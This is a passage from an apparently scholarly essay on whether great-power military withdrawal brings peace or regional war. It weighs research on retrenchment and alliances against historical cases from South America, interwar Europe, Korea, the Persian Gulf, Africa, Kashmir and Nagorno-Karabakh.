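Glaser prefers another explanation, which O'Mahony and colleagues also discuss. Officials who deal constantly with an ally may adopt its worries as their own, and once American soldiers and bases are in a region, Washington has to worry about anyone who could attack them. Both explanations fit the statistics, but only Glaser's implies that bringing the troops home would reduce American wars. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether American interests in a region shrink after the troops leave.

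### How declining powers fared when they cut back

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, compared eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power was losing ground sharply to its rivals. They found that these powers often retrenched and that retrenchment was often effective. Many scholars had expected such powers to do little about their decline except start a war while they still could, as in the two-period oilfield example.

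*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, an International Security policy brief on the article, reports that these powers usually shifted burdens to allies, cut military spending and the size of their armed forces, and avoided militarized disputes. Most of the powers in acute decline retrenched in this way, and they did markedly better than those that did not. Britain, for example, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled colonial quarrels with France and Russia over the next five years, which let it bring warships home to face Germany.

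MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, covers sixteen cases of both leading and middling powers, again starting in 1870, when reliable figures for national output begin. Defense One (2018) summarised the finding as "prompt, proportionate retrenchment": to avoid bankruptcy, most states cut back soon after they began to decline, and by about as much as they had declined. The 2011 article similarly found that the speed of a state's decline explained how much it cut and in what way, and that democratic politics, bureaucracies and interest groups did much less to prevent cuts than other scholars had claimed.

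This is the best historical evidence that a great power can do less abroad without disaster. It also partly answers Taliaferro's doubt that the United States could bring itself to give up its position, since great powers with similar reasons to hold on have often given up part of theirs.

But the study is weaker evidence about Monteiro's prediction than it seems. The policy brief lists staying out of disputes among the things retrenching states do. If that is part of the policy, it can't also show that the policy brings peace. Selection is also a problem. A country with patient rivals can safely cut its army, while one that expects an invasion next year cannot, so the countries that retrenched may have done better partly because they were safer to begin with.

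None of the powers in these cases was a unipole, either. Britain in 1902 was one of several great powers, and when it withdrew its ships from the Pacific, Japan's navy could take over much of their work. A unipole that withdraws has no comparable power to take over its commitments, but it should find cutting back safer for itself than Britain did because it has no rival of equal strength.

Britain's retrenchment was also partial. The agreements with France and Russia that let it save money also tied it more closely to them, and it joined their war in 1914. A complete withdrawal would end such ties. The cases therefore suggest that reducing commitments is often wise, but they can't show that ending all of them would keep a country at peace. MacDonald and Parent also judge success by what happens to the power that cuts back, so they leave out any wars among the states it stopped protecting.

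### Whether alliances draw the United States into wars

If alliances often drag the United States into other countries' quarrels, ending them should keep it out of wars. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined all 188 militarized disputes in which the United States took part between 1948 and 2010 to see how often there was evidence that an alliance had drawn it in.

According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, Beckley looked for evidence that an alliance might draw a country into conflict by putting its reputation at stake, leading its officials to share an ally's interests, provoking the ally's enemies or making the ally bolder. He contrasted this with a "freedom of action" hypothesis, which implies that an alliance leaves the United States able to choose which conflicts to enter.

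Beckley concluded that alliances had drawn the United States into significantly fewer conflicts than many observers assume. In an article for the website War on the Rocks, he blamed costly American wars on decisions made at home, and said leaders needed to define the national interest more modestly and choose interventions more carefully.

His critics pointed to Vietnam, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner called a rather large exception to the finding. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, which quoted him, agreed that allies don't always draw the United States into foreign conflicts but maintained that they had done so several times since 1945. Counting disputes gives Vietnam the same weight as each of the other 187, but it killed more than 58,000 Americans, more than any other American war in the period. A small risk of a war like that could be a good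 reason to end an alliance.

Counting also misses some kinds of influence. Officials who have come to share an ally's view of a threat will sincerely say that they fought for American interests, and the records will suggest that they chose freely. Beckley included this possibility among his mechanisms, but documents are less likely to reveal it than the others.

Beckley's finding is a stronger objection to some advocates of restraint than to Monteiro. Posen's argument depends on reckless allies drawing their protector into wars. Monteiro's does not, so he can accept the finding and still predict frequent American wars. But Beckley's explanation weakens Monteiro's claim that disengagement would bring the United States peace. If American leaders have fought mostly because of how they saw their country's interests, ending the alliances and bringing the troops home would not be enough to stop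 them. They would also have to define those interests more narrowly, and a government that did so could avoid many of these wars without withdrawing.

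## Withdrawals before 1990

Statistical studies of American troop numbers mostly examine small changes, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an outside power leaves. There have been a handful of real departures. Useful questions about each are what the outside power gave up, which quarrels it left behind, what happened next, whether it came back to fight, and what else could explain the result.

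Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, distinguishes four types of withdrawal. A great power can cut back, withdrawing some troops but keeping its influence; delegate, withdrawing all its troops and relying on friendly local governments; downsize, reducing its military, economic and diplomatic involvement together; or abandon a place, ending all three. He argues that rivals can exploit a withdrawal only when the great power loses its authority over the place, and that it can often keep that authority without troops.

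Graefrath's example of delegation is Romania, which stayed in the Soviet bloc after Soviet troops left in 1958. The example is weaker than it looks, because Romania became steadily more independent in the 1960s and refused to join the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Still, no war followed the withdrawal. Graefrath asks whether rivals gain from a withdrawal, while Monteiro asks whether neighbours fight after one, but the difference between withdrawing troops and giving up authority matters to both questions.

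### South America, 1932–41

In the 1920s the United States influenced South America through loans, trade and mediation in disputes between countries, not by stationing an army there. That influence shrank around 1930, and South American states then fought three times within a decade. In June 1932 Bolivia and Paraguay went to war over the Chaco, a large, dry and thinly populated plain between them. The war killed about 100,000 people before it ended in 1935. In September 1932 armed Peruvians seized Leticia, an Amazon river port that Peru had ceded to Colombia, and the two countries skirmished until the following May. In July 1941 Peru invaded Ecuador and occupied one of its coastal provinces.

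Butt (2013), in *Anarchy and Hierarchy in International Relations*, argues that these wars broke out because the United States had stopped providing justice, meaning somewhere a state can take a grievance and expect a settlement. Scholars usually call international politics anarchic because no authority stands above states, but Butt thinks powerful states often supply some of what a government would, including justice, and smaller states defer to them in return. Without justice, states go back to using force. In Butt's account, Washington let this role lapse because of the Great Depression and the Good Neighbor policy, under which it gave up intervening in Latin America.

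Butt's mechanism works more like the outsider in the oilfield example who keeps the peace by enforcing a bargain than like Joffe's pacifier, which makes attack hopeless.

The United States had played this role before. In 1910 it helped Argentina and Brazil talk Ecuador and Peru out of a war. In 1925 its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, brokered the agreement that cleared the way for Peru to hand over Leticia. Four years later Chile and Peru divided two disputed provinces after American mediation.

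The Chaco is the best comparison because the same two states quarrelled over the same land before and after the change. In December 1928 Paraguayan soldiers destroyed a Bolivian fort, and Bolivia retaliated. Diplomats from across the Americas, already meeting in Washington, persuaded both governments to accept a commission, which settled the incident the next year. A similar clash over a fort in June 1932 led to three years of war. By then Bolivia, like Peru, had stopped paying its foreign debts, so American bankers and diplomats could no longer use new loans as leverage.

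The timing fits Butt's argument only loosely. Franklin Roosevelt announced the Good Neighbor policy in March 1933, after two of the three conflicts had begun, though his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had already started to withdraw marines from Central America and the Caribbean. The United States also kept mediating. Bolivian and Paraguayan delegates were negotiating in Washington under an American chairman when the Chaco fighting started, and the United States, Argentina and Brazil offered to mediate between Ecuador and Peru two months before Peru invaded. Butt's case therefore depends more on a loss of American leverage, which is harder to date, than on a loss of interest.

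The Depression is the most serious rival explanation, because it could have caused the wars even without U.S. disengagement. It brought down governments across the continent in 1930 and 1931, and the new rulers in Bolivia and Peru were unpopular and could gain from a national cause. Bolivia also had an old motive, since it had lost its coast to Chile in the 1880s and wanted a route to the Atlantic through the Paraguay River.

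Three wars in ten years may also be less of a pattern than they seem. Counting the border wars between Ecuador and Peru in 1981 and 1995, South American neighbours fought about five wars in the twentieth century. If those wars had occurred at random times, there would be about a one in five chance of at least three falling within some ten-year period. The 1981 and 1995 wars also fit poorly with Butt's argument, because by then the United States was a formal guarantor of the border.

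Some scholars doubt that the continent's peace ever depended much on Washington. Terradas (2018), in *Ordered Anarchy*, attributes South American order to a society of states that the neighbours built themselves, and he includes the Chaco War among his cases. His view has some historical support. South American states fought no major war between 1884 and 1932, and for most of that time Britain had more money invested in the continent than the United States did. Argentina's foreign minister, Carlos Saavedra Lamas, led the mediation that ended the Chaco War and won the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

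The United States stayed out of all three conflicts and suffered almost no harm as a result. It came back as a mediator when it needed the region. In January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, it joined Argentina, Brazil and Chile in pressing Ecuador to accept the loss of most of the land it claimed.

### Europe and Asia between the world wars

After the First World War, the Senate rejected the peace treaty that President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated, and with it American membership of the League of Nations. Wilson had also promised, together with Britain, to defend France against a German attack. The Senate never voted on that promise, and Britain's promise lapsed because it depended on the American one. The last American occupation troops left the Rhineland in January 1923, the same month that French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to collect unpaid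 reparations.

Many histories call this period isolationist, and critics of restraint treat it as a warning. But Braumoeller's *The Myth of American Isolationism* defines isolationism as a state's voluntary abstention from security politics in an area where it could exert control, and argues that the United States never abstained in this way. Even League membership had wide support. The final Senate vote was 49 to 35 in favour of joining with conditions attached, seven votes short of the two-thirds majority the treaty needed.

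In Braumoeller's account, the United States then used money instead of troops. By the end of 1923 the Ruhr occupation had helped wreck Germany's currency, and the French franc had lost 40 percent of its value. A committee under the American banker Charles Dawes rescheduled Germany's debts and arranged a loan of $200 million. France needed American loans too, and to get them it had to give up its right to punish Germany by seizing territory. When talks on a border treaty stalled in 1925, American officials indicated that Europe would get little more credit without a settlement. Germany, France and Belgium then agreed at Locarno to respect their shared borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. Braumoeller thought the American intervention over the Ruhr might have prevented a war between France and Germany.

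The same approach worked in Asia for a time. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States persuaded Britain and Japan to scrap dozens of warships and end their alliance with each other. The United States could credibly threaten to outbuild Britain if the talks failed. In return, it promised Japan not to build new fortifications in the western Pacific, which left the Philippines, then an American colony, hard to defend.

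Braumoeller is convincing about the 1920s, but the 1930s went differently, as he partly acknowledged. American lending to Europe collapsed with the Depression, and the Neutrality Acts of 1935 to 1937 banned arms sales and loans to countries at war. He regarded these laws as a compromise, because some supporters wanted to punish aggressors with an embargo, but he conceded that they ruled out the kind of financial diplomacy that had worked in the 1920s. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, Roosevelt told European leaders that the United States would accept no obligations in the negotiations.

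Europe therefore followed much the same course as South America. American money helped to contain quarrels in the 1920s, the money ran out, and the quarrels turned into wars. The same doubt applies here, because the Depression cut off American loans but also put millions of Germans out of work and helped bring Hitler to power. An American guarantee might have made France bolder when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, but nobody can know whether it would have deterred him.

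Braumoeller blamed American inaction in the late 1930s on a widely shared misjudgement. About 95 percent of Americans wanted to stay out of a European war, but most also expected Britain and France to hold out against Germany. The French army had an excellent reputation, and the German navy in 1939 had only 102 vessels, more than half of them submarines. In Monteiro's terms, the United States was passing the buck, relying on other states to contain Germany. When France surrendered in June 1940, no state on the continent was left to do so.

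American policy then changed quickly. Congress had planned to spend less than $2 billion on defence in 1940 and ended up approving $10.5 billion. The share of Americans who wanted to help Britain win even at the risk of war rose from 28 percent in April 1939 to 59 percent in December 1940. In September 1941 Roosevelt ordered the navy to fire on sight at German and Italian warships in the western Atlantic, and a German submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James* the following month. The United States was already fighting an undeclared naval war when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

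The attack came from a region that the United States had never fully left. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The United States still held the Philippines and kept small garrisons in China, and in August 1941 it cut off Japan's oil. Japan chose to attack before its reserves ran out. Monteiro could reasonably say that a fully disengaged country would not have imposed an embargo, so the attack doesn't refute his claim that disengagement keeps a state at peace.

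How much the interwar years reveal about withdrawal depends on whether the United States was isolationist then, which Braumoeller disputes. Charles Kupchan, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from his book on isolationism, argues against scholars who deny that the country was ever isolationist. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine that favours restraint, replied that Kupchan was keeping alive a myth that makes restraint look discredited. If the United States was engaged all along, the period can't prove that withdrawal causes wars. Braumoeller (2013), in *Why “Isolationist” Obscures More than It Reveals*, thought genuine isolationism extremely rare and gave as examples China in the later Ming dynasty and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who closed the country for two centuries. His examples support Taliaferro's doubt that any modern great power would disengage completely.

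### South Korea, 1949–50

American troops occupied the southern half of Korea in 1945 and Soviet troops the north. Each superpower left behind a government that claimed the whole peninsula. The last American combat regiment left at the end of June 1949. About 500 advisers stayed, but there was no defence treaty. In Graefrath's terms the United States was delegating, but to a government that could not defend itself. Washington had refused South Korea tanks and combat aircraft, partly because it feared that President Syngman Rhee would use them to invade the north.

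North Korea attacked on 25 June 1950, less than a year after the last US regiment left South Korea. This seems to be the clearest case of a withdrawal permitting a war, and historians can check what the attackers were thinking in documents from Soviet archives.

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, asked Stalin for permission to invade the south. Stalin refused, saying that the northern army was not strong enough, that American troops were still in the south and would intervene, and that the Soviet Union had agreed to the dividing line at the 38th parallel. By August the American troops had left, and Kim was arguing that the line no longer bound him. Their presence had evidently helped to hold the north back.

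The American withdrawal from South Korea was not enough to win Stalin's approval for an invasion. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks, a public-radio documentary unit, that Stalin at first took the withdrawal as a sign that the south was about to attack. When no attack came, he grew bolder, and in the early autumn he was willing to consider Kim's proposal to invade, but he turned it down. According to *Stalin’s Korean U-Turn* (2018), he objected that the north was unprepared, that the international situation was unfavourable and that the United States would probably intervene. Mao Zedong, who had just won the Chinese civil war, wrote to Stalin in October to oppose an invasion, and in December he said that China needed three to five years of peace.

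Stalin changed his mind early in 1950. According to the record of his talks with Kim that April, which Weathersby describes in American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, he put the communist victory in China first among the changes that now made an attack possible. That victory freed tens of thousands of experienced Korean soldiers who had fought on Mao's side. The Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Mao had not expected the decision. In *Ciphered Telegram*, Roshchin (1950) reported to Stalin from the Soviet embassy in Beijing that Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had come to him late on 13 May to pass on what Kim had just told Mao about the changed situation.

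American signals may have mattered too. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described a line of defence in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and a week later the House of Representatives rejected an aid bill for the country by one vote. Historians still disagree about how much weight Stalin gave to Acheson's speech.

The withdrawal of American troops was only one of several reasons Kim's chances of winning had improved. Soviet tanks mattered as much, since North Korea had about 150 and the South had none. But in the autumn of 1949 Stalin still thought the United States would probably intervene, and by the spring of 1950 he thought it probably would not. If an American regiment had still been in South Korea, he would have been much less uncertain about this.

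The guess that the United States would not defend South Korea was wrong. President Truman ordered ground troops into the Korean War five days after it began, and more than 36,000 Americans died in it, along with two to three million Koreans and Chinese. The United States had left South Korea without telling anyone that it was prepared to defend the country. It made the same error in 1990, when it did not make clear that it would defend Kuwait before Iraq invaded.

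Graefrath points out that the United States reduced its forces in South Korea and Japan from the 1970s onwards without any comparable result. It had more than 40,000 troops in South Korea in the mid-1970s and fewer than 36,000 by 1992. But by the 1970s it had a defence treaty with South Korea, and it usually offered extra aid with each cut. The reductions still frightened South Korea into starting a nuclear weapons programme.

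### The Persian Gulf after 1971

Britain had protected the small Arab states of the Gulf since the nineteenth century. By the 1960s it did so with perhaps 6,000 troops and some aircraft and ships. In January 1968, after a currency crisis, the British government announced that it would leave by the end of 1971. The ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for the troops to stay, but Britain declined.

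In a 2014 article on oil security in the Gulf from 1945 to 2011, the political scientists Joshua Rovner and Caitlin Talmadge compared times when the leading outside power kept a heavy military presence, a light one or none. According to Knowt's *Hegemony Force Posture and Public Good*, a set of study notes on the article, they found that a light British presence was enough to keep oil flowing in the low-threat period up to 1971. The standard example is Kuwait. Iraq claimed the country within days of its independence in June 1961, Britain rushed in several thousand troops, and no invasion came. Historians doubt whether Iraq was about to invade, so the episode is at best weak evidence for this finding.

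The British left with some care. Before they went, Iran gave up its claim to Bahrain after a United Nations mission found that the islanders wanted independence, and six of the sheikhdoms agreed to form the United Arab Emirates. But on 30 November 1971, the day before British protection expired, Iranian forces seized two small islands from Ras al-Khaimah, one of the sheikhdoms, and Britain did nothing.

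No major war followed for nine years. The United States did not replace the British garrison. It sold billions of dollars' worth of weapons to Iran and relied on Iran and Saudi Arabia to keep order. Iran and Iraq clashed along their border in 1974 and early 1975, then agreed to share the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between them. Iraq, the weaker side, accepted terms it disliked.

The 1979 revolution then brought down Iran's government, which had taken over much of Britain's role, and installed one hostile to the United States. The new rulers purged the army's officers, and the United States cut off the supply of spare parts after its diplomats were taken hostage. Iraq abandoned the 1975 agreement and invaded in September 1980. Like A in the two-period oilfield example, it had a good chance of winning then and a worse one once its neighbour had recovered. The war lasted eight years and killed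 perhaps half a million people.

Britain's departure permitted the war in the sense that it left no outside force close enough to make Iraq hesitate. But the revolution was the obvious trigger, and 6,000 British troops in Bahrain and Sharjah would hardly have stopped the Iraqi army from crossing a land border with Iran. The nine years without a major war after Britain left also complicate the case for a light presence, because low threats may explain the calm both before and after the withdrawal.

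Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours restraint, argues that the United States achieved its aims in the Middle East during the Cold War through aid, weapons and covert action, even though it had permanent bases only in Bahrain and Turkey and rarely sent forces into action. This is a fair argument about American interests, since oil kept flowing through most of the Iran–Iraq war and its price had collapsed by 1986. It is much weaker as an argument about peace, because Israel and its Arab neighbours fought repeatedly in the same years.

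Britain largely stayed out. It sent a few warships to escort merchant vessels, and its officers helped Oman defeat a rebellion that lasted until the mid-1970s. Britain avoided most of the burden because a stronger ally, the United States, had to intervene instead. President Carter declared in January 1980 that the United States would fight to prevent an outside power from controlling the Gulf, and in 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers. An Iraqi missile killed 37 American sailors that May, and the following year American ships and aircraft sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in a single day.

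### Why the United States did not leave Europe

Britain could hand responsibility for the Gulf to someone else, but the United States failed when it tried to hand responsibility for western Europe to the Europeans in the 1950s. *Stuck Onshore*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes this as America's most determined attempt ever to withdraw from an important region.

American leaders planned to build up European armies until they could face the Soviet Union alone, and then bring American troops home. In 1949 a senator asked Acheson whether NATO would require large numbers of American troops in Europe more or less permanently, and Acheson answered with a flat no. Eisenhower, then NATO's military commander, wrote that the whole project would have failed if the troops were not back within ten years.

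West Germany was essential to NATO's defence. France planned to expand from five divisions to twenty by the end of 1953. Even so, American analysts estimated that NATO's members on the continent would have only about 78 percent as many trained soldiers as the Soviet bloc, 30 percent as many armoured vehicles and 10 percent as many artillery pieces. They thought West Germany could support a million more men. NATO also needed to fight on West German soil because its armies would otherwise have too little room to retreat.

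Rearming West Germany might provoke the Soviet attack that its army was supposed to prevent. The CIA thought that Moscow would seriously consider war if it could not stop German rearmament any other way. In October 1950 the Soviet government declared that it would not accept a new German army. American officials saw this risk and were willing to take it, because they trusted their lead in nuclear weapons to deter an attack while West Germany rearmed. The French and the West Germans were unwilling, since they would have had the Soviet army on their territory if deterrence failed.

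France therefore stalled by proposing a European army in which German soldiers would serve in units of no more than a thousand men. French officials later admitted that they had devised the scheme to prevent German rearmament. Washington accepted a revised version allowing twelve German divisions. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, then demanded an end to the occupation regime in exchange, which prolonged the negotiations for years. Meanwhile the Korean War had begun, and the United States sent four more divisions to Europe. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected the European army by 319 votes to 264. West Germany joined NATO the next year, with limits on its forces and an American general in overall command.

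*Stuck Onshore* attributes this outcome mainly to fear of a preventive Soviet attack. France was rearming hard at the time, and Acheson and his successor, John Foster Dulles, openly threatened to abandon allies who didn't cooperate, which counts against the usual explanation that Europeans preferred to let Americans pay. French fear of a strong Germany is a better rival explanation, but it does not account for Adenauer's delays, since he would hardly have feared his own army. Adenauer also had a reason to bargain slowly apart from fear of a Soviet attack, because each delay brought his country closer to full sovereignty. He did tell party colleagues that Germans should not lift a finger in case someone smashed it, so fear was probably part of his thinking, but it is hard to separate from his other motives.

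The Soviet Union was not eager for the Americans to leave either. In 1955 its ambassador in Washington described a complete American departure from Europe as a very distant prospect. Moscow could tolerate a West German army under American control much more easily than one that had replaced the Americans. The American presence, which Joffe called a pacifier, seems to have eased the Soviet Union's fear of Germany as well.

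This history shows a gap in the argument that a protector should leave slowly, staying until its ally's new forces are ready. Leaving slowly works in the oilfield example because A is certain the protector will fight in the meantime. The West Germans were not certain of this, even though the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Eisenhower tried again after 1956 by offering allies more control over nuclear weapons, but Soviet pressure on Berlin from 1958 made Bonn draw back. The Kennedy administration finally accepted that the troops would stay.

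*Stuck Onshore* concludes that withdrawing from Europe would be easier today, because Russia is in no position to attack the larger European states while they rearm, but that South Korea and Taiwan might now feel as exposed as West Germany did. This partly supports Mearsheimer and Walt, who would leave Europe and stay in Asia, though they don't emphasise this reason.

The withdrawal from Europe failed because Washington was unwilling to lose western Europe and gave in to its allies there. It left South Korea, which was just as exposed, because its military planners thought the country had little strategic value. Great powers mostly complete withdrawals from the places they value least, so the record contains few examples of what happens when they leave the places they value most.

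### Which cases fit the prediction

| Case | What the outside power gave up | What followed among those left | Did it stay out? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South America, 1932–41 | Lending and some of its influence as a mediator | Three wars in ten years | Yes | The Depression |
| Europe and Asia, 1919–41 | A guarantee to France, then financial influence | War in Asia from 1931 and in Europe from 1939 | Only until 1941 | The Depression and the aims of Germany and Japan |
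| South Korea, 1949–50 | All combat troops | Invasion within a year | No | Communist victory in China and Soviet arms |
| Persian Gulf, 1971–88 | All its bases and treaties of protection | Iran–Iraq war after nine years | Mostly, but the United States did not | The Iranian revolution |
| Western Europe, 1949–63 | Nothing, in the end | No war | No war to join | Not applicable |

South America fits both parts of Monteiro's prediction, that neighbours will fight and that the departing power will be at peace. The Gulf fits both parts for Britain, but only if one accepts a weak link between Britain's departure and a war nine years later. Korea and the interwar period fit only the first part, because the United States ended up fighting in both cases. The Western European case doesn't test either part.

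These cases are also well known partly because wars followed, and peaceful withdrawals get less attention. In 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all withdrew their troops from Austria, which became neutral and has been at peace ever since. Austria had a long dispute with Italy over the German speakers of South Tyrol, but neither government thought it worth a war. Miller's theory would predict roughly this where few people want to move borders by force.

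None of these cases involved a unipole. The United States was one of several great powers in the 1930s and one of two in 1949, and Britain was no longer a great power by 1971. This matters most for Korea. Kim needed Stalin's tanks and permission, and in a world with one great power he would have had no such sponsor. Truman sent troops back mainly because he saw the invasion as a Soviet test of American resolve. A unipole that had left Korea would have had less reason to return, and might have let the south fall.

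## Withdrawals since 1990

The United States had largely left Africa by the time Monteiro wrote his article. He dated its disengagement to 1994, when its troops came home from Somalia, but he did not look at what followed. Two of the continent's deadliest modern wars began in 1998. They are only a rough test of his prediction, because the United States had never protected Africa as it protected Europe or Japan.

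### Africa after Somalia

American troops landed in Somalia in December 1992 to guard food deliveries during a famine. After Somali militiamen killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced that the rest would leave, and they had gone by the end of March 1994. Days later, extremists in Rwanda began a genocide that killed perhaps 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. The United States sent no troops to stop it and supported cutting the small United Nations force already there.

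Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in May 1998 over Badme, a small border town. Both governments had grown out of rebel movements that together overthrew Ethiopia's military regime in 1991, and Eritrea became independent with Ethiopia's consent in 1993. They then quarrelled over trade, ports and the new currency that Eritrea introduced in 1997. The war hardly moved the border and killed tens of thousands of soldiers before it ended in December 2000.

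No great power had promised to defend either side, which fits Monteiro's account. But the United States regarded both governments as friends, useful against the Islamist government of neighbouring Sudan, and gave both aid. American and Rwandan officials proposed a peace plan within weeks of the start of the fighting, and Clinton persuaded both sides to stop air raids for a time. Meanwhile, both armies bought aircraft and other weapons from former Soviet states. The United States tried to stop this war and failed, so the war is weak evidence about what happens when American influence disappears.

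The war in Congo is a better example of a regional war permitted by a dominant power's disengagement. In 1996 Rwanda invaded the country, then called Zaire, to break up refugee camps from which the perpetrators of the genocide were raiding Rwandan territory. With Ugandan help it replaced Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's ruler since 1965, with the rebel leader Laurent Kabila. Kabila soon fell out with his backers, who invaded again in August 1998, and Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent troops to save him. Estimates of deaths by the war's formal end in 2003, mostly from disease and hunger, run into the millions, though demographers dispute the highest.

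The United States had supported Mobutu as an ally against the Soviet Union, but it cut off most of his aid in the early 1990s, as the Cold War ended and before American troops left Somalia. By 1996 his soldiers were barely paid and could not stop an invasion by Rwanda, a country with about a ninetieth of Zaire's territory. The loss of American support therefore helped to make the war possible. The United States also had friendly relations with Rwanda's new government and trained some of its soldiers, so Rwanda could expect little American objection. Whatever Washington did, Rwanda had a strong reason to attack, because the perpetrators of the genocide were camped across the border.

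African states had also fought one another while outsiders were deeply involved. South Africa and Cuba sent troops to Angola in 1975, Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, Tanzania overthrew Uganda's government in 1979, and Chad fought Libya in 1986 and 1987. Monteiro took his data on wars from the Correlates of War project, which lists only one interstate war south of the Sahara between 1994 and 2007, between Ethiopia and Eritrea, because it classifies the Congo war as a civil war. The count gives no evidence that American disengagement made interstate wars in Africa more likely.

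The United States stayed out of both wars, as Monteiro would expect, but it was still attacked in Africa. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, 12 of them Americans, and the United States responded by firing cruise missiles at Sudan and Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda's main grievance was the American presence in the Middle East, which supports Monteiro's argument that leaving one region does not bring the unipole peace if it stays dominant in another.

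### Kargil

Monteiro's example of a regional war is the Kargil war of 1999, the only war between major powers he found after the Cold War. In May, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain posts on its side of the line dividing Kashmir. The soldiers had withdrawn by 26 July, about three weeks after Clinton demanded it.

The overlap with the Kosovo war is weak evidence for Monteiro's theory, though he thought it fitted. By his count of American war years, a war that broke out at a random time between 1990 and 2011 would have had a 59 percent chance of starting in a year when the United States was fighting somewhere. Many accounts also place the first crossings of the Line of Control by Pakistani soldiers in late winter, before NATO began bombing on 24 March.

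Pakistan had local reasons to act. India had seized the nearby Siachen glacier in 1984, and Pakistani commanders hoped to cut the road that supplied Indian troops in the area. The planners seem to have expected that fear of nuclear war would restrain India and bring in foreign mediators, who would let Pakistan keep the posts.

American influence is easier to see in how the Kargil war ended. The United States had no garrison in South Asia, but it publicly took India's side over the line dividing Kashmir, and Pakistan depended on international loans that Washington could obstruct. Indian soldiers were already retaking the peaks at heavy cost. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help and probably wanted a way out, so American pressure was only part of the reason he gave in. A disengaged United States might have refused to see him. Withdrawal could therefore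 prolong some wars even if it does not make wars more frequent.

### Authority without troops

Clinton influenced the Kargil war without a battalion in the region, so the number of troops a power brings home is a poor measure of what it gives up. Graefrath builds on this idea using the sociologist Max Weber's definition of authority as the legitimate exercise of control. A great power has authority over a place if it can coerce the people there and they accept its lead to some degree.

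A dominant power can lose its authority by becoming too weak to enforce its wishes or by losing local consent. This gives rivals an opportunity, because they no longer expect to fight a strong opponent or a hostile population. He argues that this can happen even while the power's troops are still there.

Western Europe in the 1990s is one of his cases. The United States cut its troops in Europe by about two-thirds, from an average of 311,870 between 1986 and 1990 to 109,452 between 1996 and 2000. No rival moved in, and no two members of NATO fought each other. In January 1996 Greece and Turkey, both members, came close to fighting over two uninhabited islets in the Aegean Sea. Clinton and his officials telephoned both governments, and both pulled their forces back. The Yugoslav wars of the 1990s took place outside the alliance, where American authority had never been strong.

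The South Caucasus, where Russia had long been the dominant power, suggests that a power's authority can also collapse while its troops are still present. Nagorno-Karabakh was a mainly Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan. Armenian forces won control of it and much of the surrounding land in a war that ended in 1994 with a truce Russia arranged. Afterwards Russia kept a military base in Armenia and a defence treaty with it, but sold weapons to both sides and never promised to defend the enclave.

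In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish support, and in 44 days it recovered the surrounding land and part of the enclave. About 7,000 soldiers died. Russia invaded Ukraine seventeen months later, so that war cannot explain why Moscow did not stop the attack. Azerbaijan had spent years turning oil money into weapons, including Turkish and Israeli drones. Armenia's holdings still reflected the balance of power in 1994, and it would not give them up on terms that Azerbaijan would accept. Azerbaijan, the rising side, waited until it was strong enough and then took what it had failed to get by bargaining, whereas in the oilfield example the declining side attacks before it becomes too weak.

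Russia arranged another truce and increased its presence by sending about 2,000 peacekeepers into what remained of the enclave. In December 2022 Azerbaijanis blocked the only road from Armenia, and the peacekeepers did not reopen it. On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked again, and the enclave's leaders surrendered the next day. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole population, fled within about two weeks. The Russian troops left the following year.

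Graefrath did not discuss this case, but it supports his argument, because Nagorno-Karabakh fell while Russian troops were still there. Turkey and the United States both gained influence. In August 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty in Washington and agreed to a transit route across southern Armenia named after Donald Trump.

If the only sign that a power has lost its authority is that someone defies it successfully, the theory is true by definition. A fair test needs evidence from before the event, and in this case there is some. In September 2022, Azerbaijani forces attacked Armenia itself, which Russia had a treaty obligation to defend, and Russia and its allies sent observers instead of soldiers. People in the region could therefore see that Russia's promise was unreliable a year before the enclave fell.

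It is harder to tell whether Russia was unable or unwilling to help the enclave. Its army was busy in Ukraine, but Russia also needed Azerbaijan and Turkey as trade routes around Western sanctions, and it disliked Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who had come to power through street protests in 2018. Graefrath's definition covers inability, but a deliberate choice not to act fits it less well.

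Graefrath cites Britain's departure from India in 1947 as one example of a great power abandoning a place. India and Pakistan were fighting over Kashmir within months. They would have fought even if no rival great power had profited from Britain's exit, and they have fought several more wars since.

### Afghanistan after August 2021

Graefrath argues that a great power hands responsibility to a local government only when it is nearly certain that the arrangement will work, and that there are few modern examples of failure, but the United States has had several. It left South Korea in 1949 and South Vietnam in 1973 with friendly governments in charge, and within about two years of each withdrawal an enemy had nearly destroyed South Korea and conquered South Vietnam. Both cases suggest that a government eager to leave will accept much worse odds than he assumes.

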